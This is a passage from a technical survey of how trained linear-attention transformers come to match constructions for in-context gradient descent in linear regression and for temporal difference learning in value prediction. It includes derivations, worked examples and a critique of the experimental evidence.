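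After the correction for scale, the plotted matrices look the same as the construction. With ten features, however, the loss does not depend on 121 of the 242 entries in $P$ and $Q$, and these look empty mainly because they started near zero. The evidence for a match comes from the other 121 entries. Ten on the diagonal of $Q$ should be equal, one in $P$ should be the step size, and the remaining 110 should be zero even though the loss depends on them.

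Consistent with the plots, the two networks' predictions almost coincided, and so did their derivatives with respect to the query's features. The prediction is linear in those features, so the derivative is the linear model that the layer has fitted to the prompt, such as $(1,0)$ in the example above. Both networks also make the same kind of error. The loss levelled off at about 0.2, and for this set-up the best single gradient step still leaves about half of the initial squared error. Least squares, the standard method for linear regression, would solve these noise-free tasks exactly.

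Changing the range of the inputs is a more demanding test. The prediction multiplies $x_i$, $y_i$ and $x_q$ together, so doubling all the features, which also doubles the labels, makes the prediction eight times as large, while the correct answer only doubles. Least squares scales correctly, as Zhang and colleagues point out. When von Oswald and colleagues widened the input range, the errors of the trained layer and of gradient descent grew together. When applied repeatedly to the same prompt, both soon diverged, because a step size tuned for a single step is too large for some prompts when repeated. When each update was multiplied by 0.75, both reduced the error steadily for 50 steps.

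The average of the trained and constructed weights, after rescaling, performed as well as either network. This adds less than it might seem to, because the factoring argument in the previous section already shows that if two such layers made exactly the same predictions on the whole task, the read halves of their weights would match up to a rescaling. Here the agreement is only approximate, and the averaging confirms that the remaining differences don't hurt performance.

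When training cycled through a fixed set of tasks, the match was almost perfect with more than 2,048 tasks but failed with very few. With some random seeds, the loss stayed flat for a long time before dropping suddenly to that of gradient descent. Using two heads instead of one removed these delays.

### Why a gradient step is the best this layer can do

Write the bottom row of $P$ as $(p_x^\top, p_y)$, the feature-to-feature block of $Q$ as $A$ and its label-to-feature block as $b^\top$. Let $\hat S$ be the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ over the examples, $r$ the average of $y_ix_i$, and $v$ the average of $y_i^2$. The prediction is then the sum of four terms:

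$$\hat y=\big(p_x^\top \hat S A\;+\;p_x^\top r\,b^\top\;+\;p_y\,r^\top A\;+\;p_y\,v\,b^\top\big)\,x_q.$$

Negating the hidden rule flips the sign of every label and of the right answer. The first and last terms don't change, so they don't help on average when both rules are equally likely. The second term flips, but it uses only one number from $r$ and one from the query, so it can follow the hidden rule in only one direction. The third term, which is the gradient step when $A=I$ and $p_y=\eta$, can follow it in all directions.

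Ahn and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the global minimum, the lowest training loss that any weights can reach. Suppose the features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the rule's coefficients are independent standard normal numbers. In the sign convention used here, a global minimum is then

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}A&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\Big(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\Sigma+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}\,I\Big)^{-1},$$

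where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the features' variances. The layer performs one gradient step with $A$ as its preconditioner. For long prompts, $A$ is close to $\Sigma^{-1}$, which undoes the differences in scale between features. For short prompts, the second term makes the step more cautious.

For example, with two uncorrelated features of variances 4 and 1, and ten examples, the entries of $A$ are $1/(4.4+0.5)=0.20$ and $1/(1.1+0.5)=0.63$. On average, the step recovers 82% of the rule's first coefficient and 63% of its second. If both features had the same step size, the share recovered would be four times as large for the first coefficient as for the second.

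If all features are independent with variance 1, $A$ is a multiple of the identity and the best step size follows from a short calculation. Starting from zero, one step gives $w_1=\eta\hat S w$, where $w$ is the hidden rule. Since $\mathbb E[\operatorname{tr}\hat S]=d$ and $\mathbb E[\operatorname{tr}\hat S^2]=d(n+d+1)/n$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\eta \hat S w-w\|^2=d\Big(\frac{n+d+1}{n}\,\eta^2-2\eta+1\Big),$$

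which is lowest at

$$\eta=\frac{n}{n+d+1}.$$

For $n=20$ and $d=4$, the step size is 0.8, and the step leaves 20% of the initial error. A step size of 1 would get the coefficients right on average but leave 25%, because $\hat S$ varies from prompt to prompt and a longer step amplifies this variation. Von Oswald and colleagues used uniform features, which the theorem doesn't cover. For their ten features and ten examples, the same calculation gives a step size of 0.51 divided by the feature variance, instead of 0.48 divided by the variance for normal features.

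The loss is not convex in $P$ and $Q$, so a point with zero gradient might not be a minimum. Ahn and colleagues therefore split the loss into one term per feature. The term for feature $j$ is convex in the product $p\,q_j^\top$, where $p^\top$ is the bottom row of $P$ and $q_j$ is the $j$-th column of $Q$. Checking that the gradient is zero is then enough to establish a minimum.

The theorem describes one global minimum, but the argument can be extended to all of them. Each term determines $p$ and $q_j$ up to rescaling and swapping the two. After a swap, $p$ would have to point along feature $j$, and it can't point along two features at once. So with two or more features, every global minimum has zeros in the feature-to-label block of $P$ and the label-to-feature block of $Q$. With one feature, the swapped weights from the previous section are a second solution.

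Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, prove a similar theorem for noisy labels. For independent features with variance 1, every global minimum computes one gradient step. Their formula for the step size works out to $n/(n+d+1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With $n=20$ and $d=4$, raising $\sigma^2$ from 0 to 5 lowers the step size from 0.8 to 0.67.

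They also replace the linear rule with a random nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights. As long as rotating the inputs or negating the function leaves its distribution unchanged, the best layer still performs one gradient step for *linear* regression, possibly with a different step size. We therefore can't tell from the blocks of a trained layer whether its training tasks were linear, because the architecture is so limited that the same algorithm is best in both cases.

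### Whether training finds these weights

Zhang and colleagues prove that training reaches a global minimum, assuming infinitely small steps on the average loss over all tasks and a particular starting point. At that starting point, $P$ is zero except for its bottom right entry, $\sigma$, and $Q$ is zero except for its feature-to-feature block, which is $\sigma$ times a matrix of the form $\Theta\Theta^\top$ with norm 1. The scale $\sigma$ must also be below a threshold, which is 0.89 for 20 examples and four independent features.

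In that case, training ends with 1.26 in $P$ and 0.63 along the diagonal of $Q$, and multiplying these two values gives the step size 0.8. The two matrices end with equal norms because they started with equal norms. Both zero blocks that matter for the loss start at zero, and Zhang and colleagues prove that they stay at zero.

The trained step size is fixed in the weights and doesn't adapt to the prompt. A layer trained on prompts with 20 examples and tested on prompts with a million would still predict only about 80% of the correct value. Training on prompts with different feature variances doesn't fix this kind of problem. When the variances are drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the prompts are very long, the layer's average prediction is a third of the correct value. Its weights still have the same block pattern, so the pattern doesn't guarantee that the algorithm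 works well.

*In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* (2024) proves that the same two blocks stay at zero if the hidden rule $w$ comes from a finite set whose average is zero. If the average is not zero, training can change the label-to-feature block of $Q$. With $d$ independent normal features, the slope of the loss in that block at the gradient-step weights is proportional to $(d-1)$ times the average of $\|w\|^2w$. This slope is not zero for normally distributed rules with a nonzero mean and two or more features, so training would move the block away from zero. The block is zero in the standard experiment partly because the tasks are symmetric.

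Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, follow training from start to finish with merged matrices. In the theory, they fix both blocks at zero. In simulations, they start the blocks at small nonzero values, and training drives them towards zero, which is better evidence than holding them at zero would give.

Their labels are vectors, so each direction of the input has its own pair of weights, one in $P$ and one in $Q$. If the two weights start equal, their product follows a logistic curve. A product that starts at 0.0001 and ends at 0.8 takes about as long to reach 5% of its final value as it does to go from 5% to 95%. The learning speed is proportional to the square of the input's variance in that direction, so a direction with variance 4 is learned 16 times as fast as one with variance 1. The loss therefore tends to fall in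 steps, with plateaus in between. A similar slow start may explain the flat stretches that von Oswald and colleagues saw.

Separate query and key weights lengthen the plateau. Suppose there is a single feature and all factors start at the same small value $\varepsilon$. With merged matrices, the prediction depends on a product of two numbers, each growing at a rate proportional to the other, and the plateau lasts about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With separate query and key weights, it depends on a product of three numbers, each growing at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, and the plateau lasts about $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 5 units of time with merged matrices and 100 with separate weights. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reports that Zhang et al. (2025) also compared the two versions and found markedly different learning paths.

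Merged and separate weights can still end up similar after training. In *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024), both reached a nearly diagonal matrix when there were plenty of training tasks. With fewer tasks than the square of the input dimension, the separate weights had lower error on new tasks than the merged ones. Results for merged matrices are thus a better guide to the final weights than to how the weights change during training.

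The theorems and simulations treat the two zero blocks differently:

| Result | Feature-to-label block of $P$ and label-to-feature block of $Q$ |
|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | Proves that both are zero at one global minimum. The argument extends to every global minimum if there are at least two features. |
| Mahankali and colleagues | Proves which function every global minimum computes. With at least two features, the factoring argument then gives both zeros. |
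| Zhang and colleagues | Assumes that both start at zero and proves that they stay there. |
| *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* | Proves that both stay at zero from a suitable start, if the rules average to zero. |
| Mainali and Teixeira | Assumes both are zero in the theory. In simulations, both shrink from small nonzero values. |

None of these results restricts the unread half of the weights. Where a theorem shows zeros there, its authors chose them for convenience.

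### Was the setting chosen to fit the construction?

One could object that the experimental setup made the match easy. The experimenters put each example's features and label in the same token, as the construction requires, and removed the softmax. The theorem for nonlinear functions strengthens this objection because it shows how few alternatives the layer has.

Von Oswald and colleagues partly address the token layout by training a network with two attention layers on features and labels in alternating tokens. The network reached the error of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output became sensitive to the next token, which suggests that this layer copies each label next to its features and the second layer takes the gradient step. But training took about ten times as long and worked only with softmax in the first layer. The experiment shows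 that a network can learn to build the convenient layout itself, at least when each label directly follows its features.

Some mathematical results address the removal of softmax. Ahn and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for attention that replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For independent features with variance 1, the same two blocks implement the algorithm, but the step size for $n=20$ and $d=4$ rises from 0.8 to 1.29 because about half of the examples have their scores set to zero. This version assumes that the label-to-feature block of $Q$ is zero.

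Softmax itself behaves like linear attention on very long prompts if the tokens follow a normal distribution. Suppose they have mean zero and covariance $C$. Weighting each token $z$ by $\exp(u^\top z)$ and normalising shifts their average from zero to $Cu$. With $u=Qz_q$, the layer adds $PCQz_q$ to the query token, which is exactly what linear attention adds in the same limit. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this connection to compare how the two kinds of layer train on regression, again from a start with a block structure that training preserves. Ten examples are far from this limit, and a single softmax head trained by von Oswald and colleagues did not match gradient descent. (The section on softmax attention covers what happens with more heads.)

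*Context Collapse* defends the use of linear transformers differently, arguing that they share several training characteristics with full ones, such as training better with Adam than with plain stochastic gradient descent. This supports using them to study optimisation, but gives little reason to expect the same algorithm in the trained weights. Zhang and colleagues found that larger transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on regression with 20 features, handled changes in feature variances better than a single linear attention layer can, though they still did worse than least squares when the variances were largest. Even on regression, a larger network may therefore do more than one gradient step.

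### Gradient descent in language models

Von Oswald and colleagues also propose a much broader hypothesis, that transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence learn in context by gradient descent on a loss built from the prompt. They expect their own results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent on a given task from the claim that ordinary language models, trained on text, do so whenever they learn from examples. The regression experiments support only the first claim, because the networks were trained only on regression prompts.

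Some of Shen and colleagues' evidence against the second claim concerns weights. In the construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would be zero at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, but the model's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This argument is weak because the construction's matrices can be just as dense after a change of basis within a head or a rotation of the model's whole internal space. The researchers also observe that the weights of GPT-J, another language model, kept changing during training while its in-context learning on a news classification task stayed about the same, but this argument has the same weakness.

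Shen and colleagues' behavioural evidence is stronger. A gradient step on all examples at once sums their contributions, so the order of the examples makes no difference, but language models are sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B with ten different orders of eight examples and found that order affected in-context learning and gradient descent to different degrees. They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, in which gradient descent changes the weights of the whole model or of selected parts. The two changed the model's outputs differently, and the differences varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples.

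These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning is fine-tuning of the model itself. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a language model fits a small linear model inside its layers, because fine-tuning changes the language model's own parameters rather than the small model's. But nobody has to refute this second idea until someone specifies which heads do the fitting and in which coordinates. The regression papers don't identify either for a language model, so the evidence that language models learn in context by gradient descent remains weak.

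A looser connection between prompts and weight changes holds quite generally. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that the effect of part of a prompt on a token can be written as a change to the weights that follow the attention layer. For linear attention the formula is exact, and the prompt enters through a sum of products of values and keys. The identity would hold even for a network with random weights, so it is no reason to think that the change reduces any error.

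## Value prediction in reinforcement learning: weights that match temporal difference updates

Unlike linear regression, where every example in the prompt comes with its correct answer, value prediction provides no correct answers, so the network has to build its targets from the rewards in the prompt and its own earlier estimates. This requires one more block of the query-key matrix than gradient descent does.

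Reinforcement learning deals with agents that move from state to state and collect rewards. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting less: $v(s)=\mathbb E[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. A linear estimate of the value is $w^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ is a vector of $d$ features of the state. Suppose the agent moves from a state with features $\phi$ to one with features $\phi'$ and receives the reward $r$. On average, the value of the old state should equal $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the value of the new one. Temporal difference (TD) learning measures how far the estimates are from this and corrects $w$:

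$$\delta=r+\gamma w^\top\phi'-w^\top\phi,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\delta\,\phi.$$

Here $\delta$ is the TD error and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update looks like gradient descent on $\delta^2$, except that it holds the target $r+\gamma w^\top\phi'$ constant even though the target also depends on $w$.

### The TD construction

Wang and colleagues give each observed transition its own column in the prompt matrix, and put the state whose value they want in the query token:

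$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}\phi_1&\cdots&\phi_n&\phi_q\\ \gamma\phi_1'&\cdots&\gamma\phi_n'&0\\ r_1&\cdots&r_n&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each token now has three parts: the current features, the next features (already multiplied by $\gamma$) and the reward. As before, the first word in a block's name refers to the attended token and the second to the attending token. The construction is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}-C^\top&C^\top&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

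where $C$ can be any $d\times d$ matrix. With $C=\alpha I$ the network performs plain TD with step size $\alpha$. Any other $C$ acts as a preconditioner.

To see how this works, write $\delta_j$ for the number in the last slot of column $j$, which starts out as the reward $r_j$. One layer changes it to

$$\delta_j+(\gamma\phi_j'-\phi_j)^\top\Delta w,\qquad \Delta w=\frac1n\,C\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_i\phi_i.$$

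$\Delta w$ is the TD update, averaged over the prompt. The reward-to-reward entry of $P$ copies the errors $\delta_i$ from the examples. The current-to-current block of $Q$ subtracts the change in the estimated value of column $j$'s current state, and the current-to-next block adds the discounted change for its next state. After each layer, the last slot of every example therefore contains that example's TD error under the updated $w$, which the next layer uses to compute its update. The query has no next features and no reward, so its slot contains $-w^\top\phi_q$, and the prediction is the negative of that value.

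A process with two states illustrates what the blocks do. State A always leads to B with reward 0, and B always leads to A with reward 1. With $\gamma=0.5$, the true values are 2/3 for A and 4/3 for B. Each state has its own feature, the prompt contains one transition of each kind, and $C=2I$ cancels the factor $1/n$.

| Layer | TD errors before the update (A, B) | Estimated values after it (A, B) | The same without the current-to-next block |
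|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0.25 | 0.5, 1.25 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0.125, 0 | 0.625, 1.25 | 0, 1 |

Without the current-to-next block, the last slots contain $r_j-w^\top\phi_j$, and the network performs ordinary gradient descent to predict the immediate reward. Its predictions are correct after one layer and don't change after that. The current-to-next block propagates B's value back to A.

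Wang and colleagues prove that $L$ such layers perform exactly $L$ steps of TD, starting from $w=0$. To check this, they compared the construction with a direct implementation of TD, and after 40 layers the predictions differed by only about $10^{-10}$.

### The residual gradient construction

Gradient descent on the squared TD error, without holding the target constant, gives an algorithm called residual gradient. Its update is $w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\delta\,(\phi-\gamma\phi')$. The construction uses the same $P$ and fills in the second row of blocks in $Q$:

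$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}-C^\top&C^\top&0\\C^\top&-C^\top&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score now depends on the attended token through $\phi_i-\gamma\phi_i'$ instead of $\phi_i$ alone. So if a trained network has the TD pattern in the first row of blocks, the next-to-current and next-to-next blocks determine which of the two algorithms it runs.

In the two-state example, TD halves the distance to the true values with every layer, while residual gradient reduces it by only 20% per layer, even with its best step size, 0.8. With $\gamma=0.9$, the reductions per layer are 10% for TD and about half a percent for residual gradient.

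Some algorithms can't be identified from the weights alone. TD($\lambda$) is a variant of TD in which each error also corrects the estimates for states visited earlier, by an amount that shrinks with every step back. Wang and colleagues implement it with the same $P$ and $Q$ as TD but a different mask, so comparing the weight matrices would show no difference between the two. Their mask multiplies the correction by $\lambda$ at each step back, whereas the usual definition uses $\gamma\lambda$.

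### What training produced

Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network whose layers share one $P$ and one $Q$. They used four features, prompts with 30 transitions and $\gamma=0.9$. The tasks were ten-state versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test environment whose states form a row. From most states the process moves one or two places ahead, and from the last it jumps to a random state. Each task had new transition probabilities, and new rewards and features drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With only four features for ten states, a linear estimate usually can't match all the true values.

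The training method was itself a form of TD. It compared the network's prediction for the query state with the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the network's prediction for the following state, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. This procedure does not reward the network for running TD inside its layers. All 162 entries of the two 9-by-9 matrices were trainable and started from small random values, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Each of the 30 training runs, one per random seed, used 4,000 tasks.

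The trained matrices closely match the construction with $C$ proportional to the identity. During training, the bottom right entry of $P$ grew, while the average absolute value of the other 80 entries stayed close to zero. In $Q$, after scaling, the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) approached −4 in the current-to-current block and 4 in the current-to-next block. The scaled entries can't exceed 1 in absolute value, so traces near −4 and 4 require all four diagonal entries to be near −1 in the first block and near 1 in the second. The other 73 entries of $Q$ stayed small on average.

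These zeros are good evidence because, with three shared layers, all 162 entries can affect the prediction. However, the average over the 73 entries does not distinguish temporal difference learning from residual gradient well. A network that ran residual gradient would have eight more entries of size 1 among the 73, which would raise the average only to 0.11. The plots of the full matrices distinguish the two algorithms better, and they show the second row of blocks near zero.

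Networks with two and four shared layers also learned the TD pattern, and the match became cleaner with depth. But when all tasks had the same features, or the same transition probabilities and starting distribution, Wang and colleagues did not find TD in the trained network. Presumably the weights could then store facts about the tasks, which made a general procedure unnecessary.

In another run, the tasks came from CartPole, a simulation of a cart with a pole balanced on it. Wang and colleagues varied the masses, the pole length, gravity and other physical constants, and a random policy pushed the cart left or right. After training on 10,000 tasks with 250 transitions per prompt, the weights again matched the construction, with some noise. The features and rewards were still random numbers assigned to regions of the state space, so this run mainly tests whether the result holds for a different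 pattern of transitions. It doesn't show that the same weights would appear with natural features such as the angle of the pole.

### Functional comparisons

Wang and colleagues also compared the trained networks with TD by their outputs, using three measures:

- The value difference is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions, weighted by how often the process visits each state.
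- The implicit weight similarity is the cosine between TD's $w$ and the linear function that best fits the network's predictions.
- The sensitivity similarity is the cosine between the derivatives of the two predictions with respect to the query's features.

For linear attention with one to four shared layers, both cosines came close to 1 and the value difference approached zero. The same happened in a larger experiment with eight features, 60 transitions and 20 states. A cosine ignores vector length, so a network with the wrong step size could still score well on both cosines, and only the value difference would show the error. Wang and colleagues set TD's step size for the comparison by training a copy of the construction in which $\alpha$ was the only free parameter.

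They regard the match between the weights as the most definite evidence for linear attention and the three measures as auxiliary. For softmax attention, they report only the measures. A softmax head can't reproduce the construction's mixture of positive and negative scores, so its weights would have to differ. The three-layer softmax network's predictions stayed close to TD's and its implicit weights became more similar, but its sensitivity similarity fell. The softmax network's prediction generally isn't linear in the query's features, as TD's is. When the tasks guaranteed that a linear function could represent the true values, the sensitivity similarity rose instead. These results support a resemblance in behaviour on these tasks but don't show how the softmax network achieves it.

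### What scaling and averaging remove from the plots

Before plotting, Wang and colleagues flip the signs of both matrices if training ended with both reversed. This is the exact rescaling symmetry with $c=-1$, so it does not change the network's output. The flip is also needed before averaging over seeds, since weights with opposite signs would otherwise cancel out.

They then divide $P$ by its largest absolute entry and $Q$ by its largest absolute entry. This can change the network's output, so it is not a symmetry. It sets the step size, the product of the entry in $P$ and the diagonal entries in $Q$, to 1 whatever it was before. In the two-state example, tripling $Q$ leaves the scaled plot unchanged, but the estimates for A after one, two and three layers become 0, 4.5 and −13.5. The network still performs TD, but its step size is so large that the estimates diverge.

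Wang and colleagues justify the scaling because TD with any step size is still TD. That is reasonable for identifying which algorithm the network runs, but the scaled plots can't show whether it runs the algorithm well. Showing that requires the value difference or the unscaled product.

Averaging over 30 seeds causes a different problem, because entries with opposite signs in different networks can cancel. If an entry is randomly 0.3 in some networks and −0.3 in others, its average would typically be only about 0.05, and the plot would look nearly empty there, although the entry might matter in every network. The curves of average absolute values avoid this because they discard the signs within each network before averaging over seeds. If such entries filled the rest of $Q$, the curve would be at 0.3.

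A single stray entry can still go unnoticed in the curves, and also in the averaged plot if it is in a different place in each network. An entry of size 1 would then appear in the averaged plot as only about 0.03. Plots of individual networks would show it. *InContextTD*, the code that Wang and colleagues released, also saves diagnostic figures for each seed.

### With one layer, most entries are unread

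With a single layer, zeros in the trained weights are much weaker evidence because, as in regression, only the first $d$ columns of $Q$ and the bottom row of $P$ affect the prediction. These contain $(2d+1)d$ and $2d+1$ entries, respectively. For $d=4$, that is $36+9=45$ of the 162 entries, and the other 117 do not affect it.

| Block | Entries | Read with one layer? | TD | Residual gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
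| $Q$, current-to-current | 16 | Yes | $-\alpha I$ | $-\alpha I$ |
| $Q$, current-to-next | 16 | No | $\alpha I$ | $\alpha I$ |
| $Q$, next-to-current | 16 | Yes | 0 | $\alpha I$ |
| $Q$, next-to-next | 16 | No | 0 | $-\alpha I$ |
| $Q$, reward-to-current | 4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| $Q$, reward-to-next and last column | 13 | No | 0 | 0 |
| $P$, bottom row | 9 | Yes | 1 in the last entry | 1 in the last entry |
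| $P$, all other rows | 72 | No | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues give a second construction for one layer, identical to the original except for zeros in the current-to-next block. They report that training produces this version in one-layer networks and the original in deeper ones. But that block doesn't affect a one-layer network's output, so both versions compute the same function and the loss doesn't favor either. The block is near zero after training because it started near zero, and perhaps because weight decay shrank it further.

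One-layer TD starting from $w=0$ is also the same algorithm as in the previous section, one gradient step of linear regression, with rewards as the labels. Every estimated value is zero at $w=0$, so the TD error equals the reward and the next state's features don't affect the update.

With a second layer, the current-to-next block affects the query's estimate. The query still has no next features, but the examples do, so in the first layer the block changes the examples' last slots from rewards to TD errors. The second layer then sends these errors to the query. In the two-state example, the estimate for A after two layers is 0.5 with the block and 0 without it.

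The same algebra helps to explain a pattern in networks whose three layers have separate weights. Wang and colleagues found that the first layer closely matched the construction, while the diagonal of the current-to-next block faded from layer to layer. They suspect that the layers take on slightly different roles. For the last layer, there is a simpler explanation. Only its update of the query counts, and the query's next-feature slots are still zero if the earlier layers have written nothing there. The block is then unread in the last layer, even in a network that performs TD exactly. This fits the functional comparison, in which these networks also came close to TD. It doesn't explain the partial fading in the middle layer, where the block still affects the errors that the last layer uses. (And since the plots are averages over seeds, an unread block with random leftovers would look emptier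 than it is in any one network.)

### Whether weight decay empties the unread entries

An unread entry gets no gradient from the loss, so only weight decay can change it, and how it changes depends on a detail of the optimiser. Wang and colleagues used Adam with a weight decay of $10^{-6}$ and a learning rate of 0.001. The documentation of *InContextTD* lists the same values as defaults but does not name the optimiser.

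Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. In PyTorch, which the experiments use, Adam by default treats weight decay as a penalty, adding $10^{-6}$ times the weight to the gradient before the division. PyTorch's *AdamW* instead shrinks the weight directly, outside the division, as *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* proposed.

This estimate is inferred from these formulas, not measured. If an unread entry starts at 0.03, its whole gradient under Adam is the penalty, $3\times10^{-8}$. Adam divides this by its usual size, also $3\times10^{-8}$, plus a small constant of $10^{-8}$ that prevents division by zero. This gives 0.75, so the first update lowers the entry by $0.75\times0.001=0.00075$. The entry continues to shrink at about this pace, slowing as it gets smaller, and is close to zero after fewer than 100 updates. The tiny decay setting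 barely affects the speed because the division cancels most of it.

Under AdamW, each update multiplies the entry by $1-10^{-9}$. The paper describes 320 updates for each of the 4,000 tasks, or 1.28 million in total, but the code's defaults (five batches of 64 per task) suggest 20,000. Even after 1.28 million updates, the entry would keep 99.9% of its starting value.

If the training script uses PyTorch's default Adam, as the paper's description suggests, weight decay drove the unread entries to near zero early in training. If it uses AdamW, they still have their initial values, which are also small, so in either case their small size is not evidence about the algorithm.

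### Why training might favour these weights

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about one-layer training that concerns the average update over all tasks. They assume that the features are independent of the transitions and rewards, and that reordering the features or flipping the sign of any of them leaves their distribution unchanged. They then consider all weights of the form

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&\eta\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}cI&0&0\\c'I&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

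and show that this is an invariant set: if the weights have this form, they still have it after the next average update.

The proof uses the symmetries one at a time. Flipping the sign of all features doesn't change the predictions of such a network, because features enter them in pairs. But it flips the sign of the gradients of the reward-to-current block and of the first $2d$ entries in the bottom row of $P$, so these gradients average to zero. In the same way, flipping the sign of one feature at a time shows that the off-diagonal entries of the two remaining blocks are zero, and reordering the features shows that the diagonal entries within each block are equal. The unread blocks are zero by assumption.

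The theorem doesn't show that training reaches the set from a random start. It also doesn't single out TD within the set, which includes the layer that takes a TD step ($c'=0$), the layer that takes a residual gradient step ($c'=-c$), and everything in between.

One-layer training would plausibly avoid residual gradient because that method gives some rewards the wrong sign. With random features, the inner product of two different states' features averages to zero, so the next-to-current block mainly picks out rewards that the agent earned on its way into the query state. These count towards the state's value only if the process later returns to where it earned them, and then they count positively, whereas residual gradient subtracts them. This is a reason to expect training to avoid $c'=-c$, but it doesn't imply that the best $c'$ is exactly zero.

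*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) addresses the gaps in this result. It studies deep networks with shared layers and an idealised prompt. The prompt lists every state once, gives each state its own feature, and uses expected next features instead of sampled ones. In this setting, each layer of the TD construction replaces a state's estimate with its reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected estimate for the next state, as in the two-state example, and the predictions converge to the true values as the number of layers grows.

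They treat the size of the average training update as a loss, and their main theorem shows that for the TD weights this loss goes to zero as the depth $L$ goes to infinity. Since the loss can't be negative, the TD weights are a global minimiser in that limit. The proof multiplies a bound on the expected TD error of the network's output, which shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^L$, by a bound on the gradient, which grows no faster than about $L^2$. For $\gamma=0.9$, the leading factor of the combined bound, $\frac{L^2+L}{2}\gamma^L$, is 4.4 at three layers and about 20 at 30 layers, and it doesn't fall below 1 until 76 layers. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about the three-layer networks in the original experiment.

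A vanishing average update is also a weak kind of optimality. If all weights are zero, every gradient is zero too, so this loss is zero at any depth, although the network predicts nothing. Wang, Chandra and Zhang exclude this case by fixing the bottom right entry of $P$ at 1 and the rest of $P$, apart from the bottom row, at zero. They also fix the last row and column of $Q$ at zero. Even within these limits, the TD weights need not be the only minimiser. The residual gradient construction with a small enough step size also converges to the true values on the idealised prompt, so the same argument should apply to it. TD's speed seems a better explanation for why training finds it, since a network with few layers gets much closer to the true values with TD than with residual gradient, but nobody has proved this.

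Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove the same result for Monte Carlo training, in which the target is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. They then trained networks of 30 shared layers with both methods, on 20,000 tasks each and with 20 random starts. Both methods produced the TD pattern, with mild noise. Monte Carlo training never uses a TD error, so a network trained this way can't have picked up TD by copying its training method.

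The noise looked very similar under the two methods, which the researchers take as a sign that the weights converged to the same place. These plots are again averages, over 20 runs, so purely random deviations would mostly cancel out and leave unrelated patterns. The resemblance may come from small entries that the networks use, or from shared random starts. Setting those entries to zero and measuring the error would help distinguish the two.

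All of this work concerns predicting values under fixed behaviour. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends the constructions to algorithms that also improve the agent's behaviour, including a TD method for estimating the values of actions. The network in that paper is trained to mimic a teacher, so a match between weights and algorithm is less surprising than in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the network only had to predict values.

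## Linear regression with several layers: a block expected to be zero becomes active

The feature-to-feature block of $P$ does not affect the output of a one-layer network, but it can affect the output of a deeper one, because later layers use the features that earlier layers pass on. The construction for gradient descent sets this block to zero in every layer. When von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with several layers, the block did not end near zero, and the networks generally had lower errors than the same number of gradient descent steps.

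### How changing the features speeds up gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues explain the gain with a variant of gradient descent that they call GD++. Each layer takes a gradient step and also changes the features. In their sign convention, where the prediction is the negative of the answer slot, the weights are

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=-\begin{pmatrix}\gamma I&0\\0&\eta\end{pmatrix},$$

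and the layer changes every token, including the query, to

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma\hat S)\,x_j,\qquad y_j\leftarrow y_j-\eta\, r^\top x_j.$$

As before, $\hat S$ is the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ over the examples and $r$ is the average of $y_ix_i$. For features with mean zero, $\hat S$ is the covariance matrix of the prompt, and each of its eigenvalues $\lambda$ is the variance of the features along one direction. The layer multiplies the features along that direction by $1-\gamma\lambda$, so the variance changes by the square of this factor:

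$$\lambda\;\to\;\lambda\,(1-\gamma\lambda)^2.$$

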